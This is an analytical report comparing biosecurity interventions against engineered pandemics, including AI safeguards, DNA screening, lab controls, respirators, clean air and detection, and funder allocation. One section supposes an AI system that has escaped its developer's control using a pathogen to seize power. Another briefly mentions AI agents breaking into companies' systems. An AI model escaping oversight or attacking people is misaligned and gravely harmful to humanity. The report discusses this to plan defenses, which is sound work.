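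However, a customer refused by a supervised facility can still try to do the work by hand, so the facility alone doesn't lower the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 6% chance of success by hand and a 60% chance with an automated facility that turns away 95% of attackers. The 5% who are accepted contribute 3 percentage points to the overall chance of success, and the 95% who are refused and work by hand contribute 5.7, so the chance rises from 6% to 8.7%. If the facility reports its refusals and investigators stop half of those people, the chance falls to about 5.9%, just under the original 6%. Supervised automation therefore reduces the risk only if refusals lead to investigations or if doing the work elsewhere becomes harder.

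The second condition looks doubtful at present. Companies sell laboratory robots that fit on an ordinary bench, and GovAI expects AI to spread advanced work among more people. Experiments that need expensive equipment could still become concentrated, but a funder shouldn't count on that for simpler ones. Rules for cloud laboratories would be easiest to introduce while there are still few such laboratories, and they should include a duty to report suspicious customers from the start.

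## Assessing physical defenses and early detection

Controls on AI models, DNA orders and laboratories are meant to stop people from making a dangerous pathogen or letting one out. Physical defenses are for when those controls fail. A pathogen still has to reach a person and enter the body. A filter catches particles based on their size and motion, regardless of who, if anyone, designed the pathogen's genome.

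Physical defenses protect against many kinds of outbreak, regardless of AI's share of the risk. The same respirator works after an attack planned with a chatbot, an attack by a state that makes its own DNA, or a laboratory accident. Synthesis screening misses most of these state attacks and laboratory accidents. But physical defenses mainly reduce the harm from a pandemic rather than the chance that someone starts one, so their effectiveness is measured by the infections and deaths they prevent.

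### The four pillars

Andrew Snyder-Beattie leads biosecurity work at Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he set out a plan with four "pillars". People who have to go out would wear good respirators. Buildings would have cleaner air and surfaces, so that people could safely take the respirators off inside. Detection systems would find a new pathogen before most people had caught it. Vaccines and drugs would eventually end the emergency.

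The plan uses its first three pillars to gain time for the fourth. Developers hope to produce a vaccine within 100 days of a new threat, but Snyder-Beattie says the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about 80% of China's population in six weeks. Vaccines also tend to work against only one pathogen or a few related ones, and an attacker can choose a different one. He estimates that a national vaccine stockpile against a single disease can cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as making the pathogen.

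Snyder-Beattie's team thinks the plan could at least halve the risk of human extinction from biological catastrophes, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3% within our lifetimes, so halving it would remove 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Nobody can test these judgments directly.

Halving the risk is also a demanding target. Respirators might help only if officials detect the pathogen in time, the respirators reach people, and people wear them properly. If each step has an independent 80% chance of succeeding, all three succeed only 51% of the time. Snyder-Beattie replies that most threats wouldn't require every pillar to work. But the claim is about extinction, and a plan could make extinction much less likely without preventing a pandemic that kills millions. He calls prevention "Plan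 A" and was spending most of his budget on it when he gave the interview.

### Respirators

The plan relies most on the elastomeric respirator, a reusable mask, usually made of silicone or rubber, with replaceable filters. According to Snyder-Beattie, a good one lets in about 1 in 100 particles, fits 90% of faces without training, and works for six months before it needs new filters. A disposable N95 mask protects less on average, and people typically replace it daily.

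Some models also filter the air the wearer breathes out. If an infected person and someone nearby both wear one, the second person inhales about 1 in 10,000 of the particles they otherwise would. Snyder-Beattie thinks this would stop even measles.

That figure assumes nobody takes their respirator off. Suppose two people share a room and both remove their respirators for meals, which take up 5% of their time together. Almost all the remaining exposure then happens at meals, and the reduction falls from a factor of 10,000 to about 20. If they took turns eating, the factor would be about 900, ignoring particles that linger in the air. Simple rules about when and where to eat could therefore matter more than a better filter.

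His case for respirators relies more on physics and filter tests than on evidence that they reduce infections. He wants to know how well they fit after eight or ten hours, and he had not yet worn one for a full working week. Healthcare workers tend to dislike them because they look frightening and make it harder to talk. Condensation also builds up inside, and a beard can break the seal.

### What a national stockpile would cost

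Wiblin paid about $50 for each of his respirators, but Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that manufacturers could get the price down to $10, for example by using cheaper silicone and one filter instead of two. A $10 respirator with a 20-year shelf life costs $0.50 per person per year. The table shows the annual cost for about 340 million Americans alongside the $10 billion a year that Snyder-Beattie says the United States spends on missile defense.

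| Price of a respirator | Total purchase | Per person per year | National cost per year | Share of missile defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 (his hope) | $1.7 billion | $0.25 | $85 million | 0.9% |
| $10 (his target) | $3.4 billion | $0.50 | $170 million | 1.7% |
| $50 (what Wiblin paid) | $17 billion | $2.50 | $850 million | 8.5% |

He describes the stockpile as two orders of magnitude cheaper than missile defense. Missile defense costs about 59 times as much as the stockpile at $10 each, and about 12 times as much at $50. The comparison shows that a rich country could afford the stockpile, but not which program prevents more harm per dollar. That depends on how likely each kind of attack is and how well each defense works.

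The $0.50 also covers only the respirator. A full budget would have to include:

- storage, and delivery within days to people who may be staying at home;
- other sizes or designs for the 10% of people whom the standard model doesn't fit, or 34 million Americans, and probably for children too;
- instructions, practice and some fit testing;
- new filters if the emergency lasts more than six months;
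- earlier replacement if the 20-year shelf life, which Snyder-Beattie would like more tests to confirm, turns out to be too optimistic.

The government would also have to pay the full cost upfront. At a real interest rate of 3%, $10 spread over 20 years costs $0.67 a year instead of $0.50. Even if all these additions tripled the annual cost to about $510 million, it would still be only 5% of the missile-defense figure. The respirators for a stockpile covering 30 million essential workers would cost $300 million, an amount Snyder-Beattie thinks private donors could raise.

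### Filters and ultraviolet light in real rooms

Unlike a stockpiled respirator, clean air can protect people before anyone knows about an outbreak. Trials show that air cleaners remove particles from occupied rooms, but the evidence that they prevent infections is much weaker.

HEPA filters trap very fine particles as a fan pushes air through them. *Classroom air quality in a randomized crossover trial* (Simona, Bartell and Vieira, 2025) found 39.9% less fine particulate matter in Los Angeles classrooms with HEPA cleaners than in classrooms with other air cleaners. *Air purifiers in classrooms for infection control* (Julin, Elgersma and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian pilot study, found that portable purifiers cut fine particulate matter by 29%. Most of these particles don't carry viruses, but how well a device removes them is a rough guide to how well it removes the ones that do.

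The clearest test so far of whether air filters prevent infections did not show that they do. In *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned English care homes to receive HEPA filters or continue as usual. Among 1,158 residents in 91 homes, those with filters in their bedrooms and communal rooms had 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, compared with 1.04 for the others. After adjustment, the rate was 8% lower with filters, with a 95% range from 36% lower to 33% higher.

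The filters ran on quiet settings that residents would accept. Each bedroom unit cleaned 60 cubic meters of air an hour, less than twice the volume of a 36-cubic-meter bedroom. Residents may also catch infections from staff who wash and feed them at close range, before a filter can clean the air between them. So the trial provides little evidence about powerful filtration, but it shows that quiet portable units in ordinary use can't be assumed to prevent many infections.

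School trials haven't settled whether cleaner air reduces infections or absences. Julin and colleagues report that an Italian trial found 12.5% fewer absences with air purifiers, but the result was not statistically significant. A British trial has finished, but its findings have not been published. *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools*, a review of 62 publications, reports strong reductions in airborne particles but fewer infections or absences only in some cases.

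Ultraviolet light damages microbes instead of trapping them. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of conventional germicidal lamps in the common areas of four Australian care homes, where the lamps were switched on and off in six-week periods. Infections were 9% lower with the lamps on, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Another analysis found 12.2% fewer infections per week, but it deserves less weight because the researchers hadn't planned it in advance. The trial was designed to detect a 50% reduction, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

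Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength than conventional germicidal light. Studies suggest it is safe for skin and eyes within exposure limits, so lamps can shine directly into an occupied room. They can also clean air very quickly. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) cites a chamber study in which far-UVC removed airborne bacteria as fast as 35 to 184 complete air changes an hour would.

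Kristensen and colleagues' own trial in Danish care homes had a result that is hard to believe. Hospital-treated infections were 88% lower in a home with lamps in its common rooms than in ten homes without lamps, but only 31% lower in a home that also had lamps in residents' rooms, and that 31% difference could be due to chance. More light should not have protected people less. The homes weren't randomly assigned, and the one with the better result also cleaned its common rooms every day. The count included urinary infections, which often come from a patient's own bacteria. One author is affiliated with the company that made the lamps. The team calls the results preliminary and wants a randomized trial.

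One such trial, *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, compares far-UVC lamps with identical-looking placebo lamps in care homes over three years. According to its protocol, far-UVC's "clinical efficacy remains unproven". Researchers also need to know how much ozone the lamps produce in occupied rooms, since most measurements come from small, empty ones.

Even a small reduction in transmission could be useful if many buildings cleaned their air. Suppose each infected person infects two others, and air cleaning cuts that by 12%, to an average of 1.76. Starting from one case, the tenth round of infection would have about 285 new cases instead of 1,024. But new cases would still reach 1,024 per round a little more than two rounds later. Air cleaning of this strength would delay the pandemic without stopping it.

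### Disinfectant vapors and improvised clean rooms

Vapors are an emergency option because the materials already exist in large quantities. Snyder-Beattie favors propylene glycol, which theaters use in fog machines, and triethylene glycol, which gas companies use in processing. Both seem to kill microbes by drying them out and disrupting their membranes. He says the United States makes enough triethylene glycol to continuously treat the air in all its industrial floor space and some homes.

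He cites studies from the 1940s in which glycol vapor reduced airborne pathogens by a factor of 10,000, but that is close to the best case. He expects a factor of about 30 in a real building, where air keeps moving in and out. He believes the vapors are very safe, though he wants more studies of people who breathe them for long periods. Nobody has worked out how to redirect the glycol supply in an emergency.

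In most pandemics, people could avoid infection by staying away from each other, so they wouldn't need sealed homes. A pathogen that persists outdoors would be an exception. Snyder-Beattie's main example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that immune systems might fail to recognize because they are built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. To protect themselves from such a pathogen, people would need to blow filtered air into buildings, so that air leaks out through the cracks instead of in. Facilities for laboratory mice without immune systems already do this.

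Households might be able to copy them with fans and improvised filters, but this is still an open question. Snyder-Beattie says about 60% of US houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a HEPA filter. He knew of nobody working on the idea full time and wanted at least one person to test it and write a guide. Funding that work would be a cheap way to learn whether this part of the plan can work.

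### Detection and the timing of a response

Stockpiled respirators protect nobody until officials know to hand them out. Hospitals can find a new disease quickly if it causes unusual symptoms. Scientists sequenced the COVID-19 virus within two weeks of the first cluster in Wuhan. But when the virus began spreading in Seattle, doctors sent patients home because they seemed to have the flu. HIV, which takes years to cause severe symptoms, spread for decades before anyone discovered it.

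Metagenomic sequencing can find infections that doctors miss. Laboratories read all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, and look for anything new or unexpected. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Snyder-Beattie's program funds, was monitoring more than 20 US wastewater areas when he gave the interview. He expected that by the end of that year it would be able to detect a new pathogen before 1% of the population had caught it, which he called "not very good". Wiblin pointed out that detection at 0.1% would require about ten times as much sampling and money.

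The value of that extra sensitivity depends on how quickly the respirators arrive. Suppose infections double every three days and growth doesn't slow.

| Infected when officials learn of the outbreak | Time to deliver respirators | Infected when respirators arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 days | 25% |
| 0.1% | 14 days | 2.5% |
| 1% | None, because people already have them | 1% |

In this example, keeping respirators in homes and workplaces does more good than detecting the outbreak at a tenth of the size. It may also be cheaper, since the respirators have to be distributed eventually. Doing both works best. Officials need to decide in advance what evidence will trigger a warning, because the number of people infected doubles every three days while they debate.

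### Objections and replies

Installing and maintaining air cleaners in a country's schools, offices and shops would cost the public far more than stockpiling respirators, and the trials so far don't establish how many infections the cleaners would prevent. Governments could reasonably buy respirators first and put more money into trials before paying to install air cleaners everywhere. If air cleaners work, they would also reduce some ordinary illness, which could justify part of the cost.

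Upgrading buildings is slow, and Snyder-Beattie doesn't think far-UVC could be installed everywhere within two years. He suggests using vapors and improvised filters in the meantime, but these have been tested much less than the permanent equipment they would replace. A funder worried about the next two or three years therefore has more reason to fund respirators than changes to buildings.

Poor compliance is a more serious problem. During COVID-19, many people wore masks badly or not at all. Snyder-Beattie expects people to take more care if infection usually means death, and notes that countries contained SARS, which was about ten times as deadly as COVID-19. His argument is plausible for the extinction risks he cares about most, but less reassuring for a disease that kills 1% of those infected. Such a disease could still kill millions while many people consider the risk to themselves acceptable.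 Clean air fits Haddon's preference for measures that need no cooperation, but the evidence for it is weaker.

Respirators do little against pathogens that spread through blood, food, water or insects. Snyder-Beattie concentrates on the lungs because they are the easiest way into the body. Their surface area is about 10,000 times that of the eyes, skin is a good barrier, and people can improvise eye protection. Households can disinfect surfaces with alcohol or bleach. These measures therefore probably leave a modest gap in protection against fast-moving pandemics and a larger one against slow ones. They don't protect crops, but his team concluded that the United States could feed its population without crops by growing edible bacteria on natural gas. The infrastructure might cost $500 billion.

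Physical defenses that start after a warning also come too late for people already infected. If officials discover the outbreak when 1% of Americans have caught it, 3.4 million people are already infected. A disease that kills one in ten would kill 340,000 of them even if nobody else caught it. Apart from hospital treatment, only prevention or air cleaning that was already running could avoid those deaths.

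### Pathogens used by an AI system

An AI system might use a pathogen against people because it can't catch the disease itself. Snyder-Beattie imagines one that has escaped its developer's control but isn't vastly more capable than humans. It might expect stronger rivals soon and take a gamble to gain power. The safeguards on a company's chatbot wouldn't help if the system no longer obeyed that company. Respirators and filters would still work, and they might deter an attack by making it less likely to succeed.

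He also argues for building the defenses early, because designing a pathogen is largely a matter of information, which AI can produce quickly, whereas defenders have to manufacture and deliver hundreds of millions of physical objects. Even with a more capable AI system, defenders might not be able to make enough respirators in time unless they had started stockpiling beforehand.

Respirators and filters should also stay effective longer than screening software or model refusals as AI improves. Better AI can change a pathogen's genome, but it can't easily make the pathogen pass through a good filter or survive enough ultraviolet light. Detection is more vulnerable to AI progress, because design tools could make a pathogen's sequence look unfamiliar. Snyder-Beattie argues that recognizing a dangerous design should be easier than creating one, but this depends on defenders having good tools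 and using them continuously.

A capable adversary could succeed without defeating the filter, by attacking the electricity and deliveries that people at home depend on, releasing further pathogens while defenders were still dealing with the first, or misleading people about how to protect themselves. Snyder-Beattie acknowledges that cyberattacks or drones would make the defense much harder, and that his plan assumes someone can stop the attacks once they begin. That assumption is reasonable for a terrorist whom every government is hunting, but much weaker for an AI system running on many hidden servers. Physical defenses would therefore still need to be combined with the means to find and shut down such a system.

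## Comparing the levers for the same money

Nobody has measured how much any of these levers lowers the risk of an engineered pandemic. Researchers can measure how often a chatbot refuses, what a customer check costs or how many particles a filter catches, but someone still has to judge what those results mean for the risk. The most direct judgment comes from a 2025 survey on what AI safeguards and compulsory DNA screening would achieve together.

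### What the forecasters said

The Forecasting Research Institute published the survey in July 2025 in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, and asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Respondents then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some capability, and for some scenarios in which governments and companies had also taken precautions.

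| Scenario | Experts' median risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute recruited some of the experts at workshops on AI and biosecurity, whose attendees are probably more worried about AI than most biologists are.

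By these medians, AI accounts for most of the risk in both scenarios. It adds 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points (80%) in the virology scenario and 0.95 of the 1.25 (76%) in the influenza scenario. There, the two precautions together remove 0.85 points, which is 89% of the increase from AI and 68% of the total risk.

AI's true share of the risk could be higher than 76% to 80%, because the 0.3% is a forecast for 2028 and already includes whatever help the experts expected AI to give by then. The 89% could be too high, because screening also stops some attackers who don't use AI, so part of the 0.85-point reduction may come out of the original 0.3%. If screening removed a third of that 0.3%, the two precautions would have removed only 79% of the increase.

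Righetti estimated that AI adds a similar share of the risk from lone attackers, 85%. This isn't independent confirmation, because he checked his results against the survey, and the institute chose his five superforecasters from people who had given it good answers.

### How much weight the survey can bear

Opinions vary very widely around the medians. In the institute's follow-up survey, which used a similar question, Parry and colleagues again found a median of 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The 15 respondents who best predicted the result of the laboratory trial of novices had a median of 0.18%, which fell to 0.10% after they saw the result.

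The experts also underestimated AI's progress. Most thought AI wouldn't match the top virology team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, when the institute and SecureBio tested it. Given that result, the survey, taken literally, implies a risk of about 1.5%. Yet respondents to the follow-up survey months later still put it at 0.3%.

The two groups of respondents may have disagreed, but the first survey's question probably also inflated the answer. An expert who expected AI to match the virologists in 2032, and was told to assume it would happen by early 2026, would conclude that AI in general was advancing much faster than expected. The 1.5% therefore includes the danger from that broader progress as well as any danger indicated by a high test score. Oddly, the experts' median estimate of the risk was also higher if AI succeeded on a written test than if it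 taught half of non-experts to make influenza, which would be a far greater change.

A similar problem affects the 0.4% estimate. If all the major economies required screening, their governments would probably be taking other precautions too, and respondents may have included the effect of those precautions in their answers.

The estimate for the influenza scenario was more consistent between surveys. In the follow-up survey, respondents put the risk at 1.3% if half the novices in a repeat of the trial succeeded with AI, close to the 1.25% in the first survey. In the actual trial, about 5% succeeded. The AI-added share of 76% therefore applies if AI teaches laboratory work far better than the models of mid-2025 did.

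### What the two precautions include

The AI safeguards in the survey go well beyond what developers do now. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the scenario required frontier models to be proprietary, with closed weights, and protected against attempts to get around their safeguards. That would rule out releases like DeepSeek's if the model were at the frontier. The scenario also required suppliers in major economies to screen both customers and orders, which is much broader than the new US policy for federal grantees.

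The institute's summary gives only a combined figure for the two precautions, which doesn't show how much each contributes. If they were equally effective and independent, each alone would remove about 68% of the increase, and adding the second would remove another 22 percentage points. But one of them could also account for nearly all of the reduction. To choose between them, a funder needs the same respondents' estimates of the risk with neither precaution, with each one alone, and with both.

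One expert quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* suggested that robust DNA screening, rather than AI regulation, may be the most effective solution, because screening could make pathogens very hard for malicious people to get. The same expert expected every safeguard to have gaps.

### The four groups side by side

The table marks each entry as measured, judged or unknown. "Judged" covers expert forecasts and inferences from how a lever works.

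| Lever | Coverage | Effectiveness | Cost | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on AI models | At most AI's share, perhaps 76% to 86% if AI becomes a good laboratory teacher (judged) | Astra refused 82.9% of requests that it should refuse (measured); risk removed (unknown) | Mostly paid by developers; total (unknown) | Until open-weight models catch up (judged); their lag in biology (unknown) |
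| Synthesis screening | Most rebuilt or newly designed viruses, but not stolen samples (judged) | With strong AI safeguards, 89% of the AI-added increase (judged); risk removed at today's level of screening (unknown) | $1.18 to $14.04 for the first check on a customer (measured); cost of reaching the remaining suppliers (unknown) | Customer checks last longer than sequence checks (judged) |
| Controls on laboratory work | Accidents, theft and some insiders; few people working unsupervised (judged) | Unknown | Unknown | Weaker as automation replaces skill (judged) |
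| Physical defenses and detection | Nearly all airborne pathogens, including natural ones (judged) | 29% to 40% fewer fine particles in classrooms (measured); deaths prevented in a pandemic (unknown) | $50 for a respirator now (measured), perhaps $10 in bulk (judged) | Long for filters, shorter for detection (judged) |

The measured entries describe what a device or a company does, but not how much that reduces risk. AI models are easier to test than laboratory inspections, so a score such as 82.9% does not by itself make one lever better than another that has no score.

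How widely AI safeguards are used depends on law as well as technology. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for reviewing AI models before release or stopping a dangerous one. A funder can therefore pay for a better safeguard without any assurance that all developers will use it.

The survey covered only 2028, so it doesn't show how long each measure would stay effective. In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls AI safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis the two critical chokepoints, but expects both to come under strain as AI improves. How long laboratory controls stay effective depends partly on how quickly automation replaces hands-on skill, and NTI's *Risky Business* reports that fully automated research may be possible within a decade.

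### What $100 million might buy

Suppose a funder can spend $100 million on one lever and wants to prevent as many deaths as possible over ten years. The example uses Righetti's scenario in which AI substantially helps lone attackers, who would cause 14,000 expected deaths a year, 12,000 of them because of AI. All the other inputs are assumptions, because there are no published figures for what $100 million would achieve with any of these levers.

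In this example, screening covers 70% of the deaths and laboratory controls cover 20%. For those two levers and for AI controls, the money prevents 1%, 3% or 5% of the deaths covered, in addition to those that existing efforts prevent. The range is the same for all three so that it doesn't favor any of them. AI controls start immediately and last one, three or five years, while screening takes longer to start and then lasts three, five or seven.

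The funder could also buy respirators for 2 million people if each costs $50 with storage and delivery, 5 million if each costs $20, or 10 million if each costs $10. The respirators completely protect the people who wear them but prevent no infections in anyone else.

| Lever | Expected deaths covered per year | Years of effect (low, middle, high) | Deaths prevented: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
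| AI controls | 12,000 | 1, 3, 5 | 120 | 1,080 | 3,000 |
| Synthesis screening | 9,800 | 3, 5, 7 | 294 | 1,470 | 3,430 |
| Laboratory controls | 2,800 | 5, 7, 9 | 140 | 588 | 1,260 |
| Respirators | 14,000 | 5, 7, 9 | 18 | 61 | 158 |

Screening comes first in all three columns, but the ranges overlap so much that this is only weak evidence that it beats the other levers. The next table shows what happens when one middle input at a time is changed for the top two levers.

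| Change | AI controls | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,080 | 1,470 |
| AI causes all 14,000 deaths | 1,260 | 1,470 |
| AI controls remove 5% instead of 3% | 1,800 | 1,470 |
| AI controls last five years instead of three | 1,800 | 1,470 |
| Screening covers 50% instead of 70% | 1,080 | 1,050 |
| Screening starts three years later and ends at the same time | 1,080 | 588 |
| AI never becomes this helpful | 0 | 210 |

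Modest changes in effectiveness, durability or the starting date change the ranking of the levers, but raising AI's share of the deaths from 86% to 100% does not. If the funder can pay for one study before deciding, the study should therefore examine what the money would add and how long the effect would last. However, if AI never becomes as helpful to attackers as assumed here, AI controls fall from second place to last.

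The example understates the value of laboratory controls because it leaves out accidents, where they probably do the most good. It may also understate the value of respirators, which rank last partly because they cover only 5 million of the world's 8 billion people. Respirators would still be a reasonable purchase. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti uses, preventing 61 deaths is worth about $530 million, more than five times the price.

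Respirators do much better if the funder mainly wants to prevent human extinction. Andrew Snyder-Beattie's team thinks its four-part plan could halve the risk of extinction from biological catastrophes. Suppose a tenth of that reduction would come from equipping 30 million essential workers, who would keep food and power supplied to everyone else. Five million respirators would equip a sixth of those workers and remove about 0.8% of that risk in each year that the respirators were usable. In the ordinary epidemic above, the same respirators prevented 0.06% of the deaths.

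In the middle case, screening removes 2.1% a year for five years. Respirators still do slightly worse than screening over ten years, but they do better if they remain usable for their full 20-year shelf life. That assumes equipping a sixth of the workers provides a sixth of the benefit. If the power grid needs most of its staff to keep running, a partial stockpile could achieve much less.

### Benefits outside engineered pandemics

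Respirators and clean air also protect against natural pandemics, which may be about as likely as engineered ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports a tournament's median forecasts of the chance that, by 2100, a pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity (about 80 million people today) within a five-year period. Superforecasters gave 4% for a genetically engineered pathogen and 3.62% for a non-engineered one. Subject experts gave 10.25% and 8.14%.

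Counting natural pandemics can change which option ranks first. Suppose that, for the same money, an AI control removes 3% of the engineered risk, while cleaner air removes 2% of the risk from any airborne pandemic. On the superforecasters' figures, the AI control lowers the chance of an engineered pandemic by 0.12 percentage points and cleaner air lowers it by 0.08, so a funder who counts only engineered pandemics would choose the AI control. Including natural pandemics adds 0.07 points to the reduction from cleaner air, and the total of 0.15 puts it ahead. The order also reverses on the experts' figures. But trials of cleaner air haven't established that a 2% reduction is realistic.

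Natural outbreaks can matter even more over a shorter period. Superforecasters thought a natural pandemic of this size was twice as likely as an engineered one by 2030 (0.5% against 0.25%), while the experts thought the engineered one was slightly more likely.

AI controls also reduce risks other than engineered pandemics. The systems that monitor accounts and block dangerous answers can catch people who want help with cyberattacks, and protection against theft keeps a powerful model away from criminals of every kind. Outside testing might also reveal signs that developers could lose control of a model. If these other benefits are worth more than about a quarter of the AI control's benefit against engineered pandemics, the AI control overtakes clean air again.

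The extra benefit depends on which AI control the money buys. Better monitoring could help against cyberattacks, but removing virus data from training probably wouldn't.

Screening and laboratory controls have smaller benefits of this kind. Screening may stop someone from ordering the gene for a toxin, and safer laboratories also prevent accidents with natural pathogens. The comparison should also count harmful side effects, such as delays to vaccine research caused by an overcautious chatbot.

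A funder can get almost any ranking by counting the side benefits of only one lever. A foundation with a general mandate should count them for every lever. An agency whose budget is only for pandemics may have to leave out cybersecurity benefits, but it should still count protection against natural outbreaks. Neither should count benefits that someone else would have paid for. If a developer was already going to build a monitoring system for cybersecurity, a biosecurity grant toward it may not reduce the risk any further.

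### Errors that change the ranking

Readers of the survey can easily mistake average cost-effectiveness for marginal cost-effectiveness. Its two precautions removed 68% of the total risk, but that is the effect of a whole program of laws in several major economies, and suppliers and developers have already done some of the easier parts. A grant applicant who put that figure beside a budget of a few million dollars would be comparing the benefit of an entire policy with the cost of one project.

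When the claimed effects add up to more than the risk, some of the reduction has been counted twice. If the survey's two precautions each removed 68% of the increase when used alone, their advocates could truthfully claim 136% between them. Funders can also double count the effect of a single lever. Two foundations that each pay for half of a campaign might both report all the lives that the resulting law saves.

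Estimates that give a yearly benefit but no starting date usually ignore delay. In the example, a three-year delay cuts screening's benefit by 60%, because better AI design tools have begun to defeat the screening by the time it starts. Such delays are realistic, given the slow progress of the US rules on synthetic DNA. A funder worried about 2028 should check which measures could be in use by then.

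The costs that companies and researchers bear are the easiest to leave out, because they never appear in a funder's accounts. Suppose the screening in the example also costs suppliers and laboratories $40 million a year for five years. Its total cost is then $300 million, and it prevents 490 deaths per $100 million instead of 1,470. AI controls, at 1,080, now look about twice as good, but that figure leaves out what developers spend. If developers spend another $100 million, AI controls prevent 540 deaths per $100 million, and the two levers are nearly equal.

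A foundation may reasonably care most about what its own grant achieves, whereas a government should count everyone's costs. Either can compare levers fairly if it counts costs the same way for all of them. Even the foundation has a reason to consider companies' costs, because a company may cut back on an expensive safeguard sooner than the funder assumed if it puts the company at a disadvantage. The Belfer Center describes AI developers' voluntary safeguards as useful but "vulnerable to competitive pressure".

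## Dividing funding and people between the two causes

After a foundation chooses which interventions to fund, it still has to decide which of its teams will pay for them and whether biosecurity should have its own budget. Two of the largest private funders have made different choices. Coefficient Giving has a separate biosecurity team, while the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the AI company, includes biosecurity in a program on AI.

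### How two large funders draw the line

Coefficient has greatly increased its spending in both fields, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | AI dollars per biosecurity dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected for the year | Over $150 million so far | About 6.7 |

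The AI figures cover technical research, security and building up the field. Policy work isn't listed, so the total for AI may be higher. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organization called Resolution, is about as much as its biosecurity team has given in total this year. Still, that team has already exceeded its April forecast of more than $100 million for 2026, according to cwbakerlee (2026), in *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects*.

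Coefficient Giving's team pays for respirators, work on synthesis screening and some controls on AI models. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) includes 28 examples of work it might fund, eight of which concern AI. One is a study of how quickly open-weight models are catching up in biology, which would help show how long developers' safeguards stay useful.

In March 2026, Bret Taylor announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expects to spend at least $1 billion over a year across all its programs. Wojciech Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides one of those programs, "AI resilience", into biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for the whole program but gave no figure for biosecurity alone.

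One of the foundation's biosecurity grants gives $17.2 million to SecureBio's detection team, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. Coefficient funds the same team. The foundation's separate life sciences program is putting more than $125 million into open scientific data, including epidemiological data, according to *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026).

Coefficient's biosecurity team pays for AI safeguards, and the OpenAI Foundation's AI program pays for wastewater sequencing. A budget's label is therefore a poor guide to what the money buys. The label has more effect on what biosecurity has to compete with. Zaremba has to weigh biosecurity against cybersecurity in a year when AI agents have broken into real companies' systems. At Coefficient, biosecurity has its own staff, but one person leads grantmaking in both AI and biosecurity and can compare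 them.

### Cotra's advice to generalists

Ajeya Cotra puts the existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) from AI at about 20–30% and from biology at 1–3%. But she thinks some people working on AI safety and policy should move to biosecurity, namely generalists who are good at operations, analysis, writing and getting things done. She was Andrew Snyder-Beattie's colleague at Coefficient when she gave this advice.

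Her main reason is that fewer people work on biosecurity and more of the work is straightforward. Someone can stockpile respirators or improve sterilization equipment and see whether it worked. In AI, especially outside technical research, it is often hard to tell whether a project helps. She thinks the move would suit engineers and physicists who don't want to do machine learning, and says a background in biology matters less than people assume. She also says biosecurity isn't her field and that she relies partly on others to judge the size of the risk.

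Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people work full-time on strategies for the worst biological catastrophes. His best example of what a small group can do concerns mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that immune systems might not recognize. He used to put the chance of extinction from them at 1% to 2%, but lowered it to perhaps 0.25% after many of the scientists who had wanted to build them argued against doing so. If he is right, they reduced the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points, as much as lowering the risk from AI from 25% to 24.25%. Nobody can check those numbers, but the work needed very little knowledge of AI.

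A simple model shows how one more person can be more useful working on the smaller risk. Suppose each doubling of the people in a field removes the same share of its risk. The value of one more person is then proportional to the risk divided by the number of people already working on it. For example, take the middle of Cotra's ranges, with 100 people working on biology and 2,000 on AI (the 2,000 is an invented figure).

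| | Risk | People | Risk divided by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 2,000 | 0.0125 |
| Biology | 2% | 100 | 0.02 |

In the model, the next person achieves 1.6 times as much in biosecurity as in AI, but after about 55 people have moved, moving more gains nothing. If the biological risk is 1% instead of 2%, nobody should move. The model therefore supports Cotra's advice to some generalists, but not moving everyone out of AI organizations.

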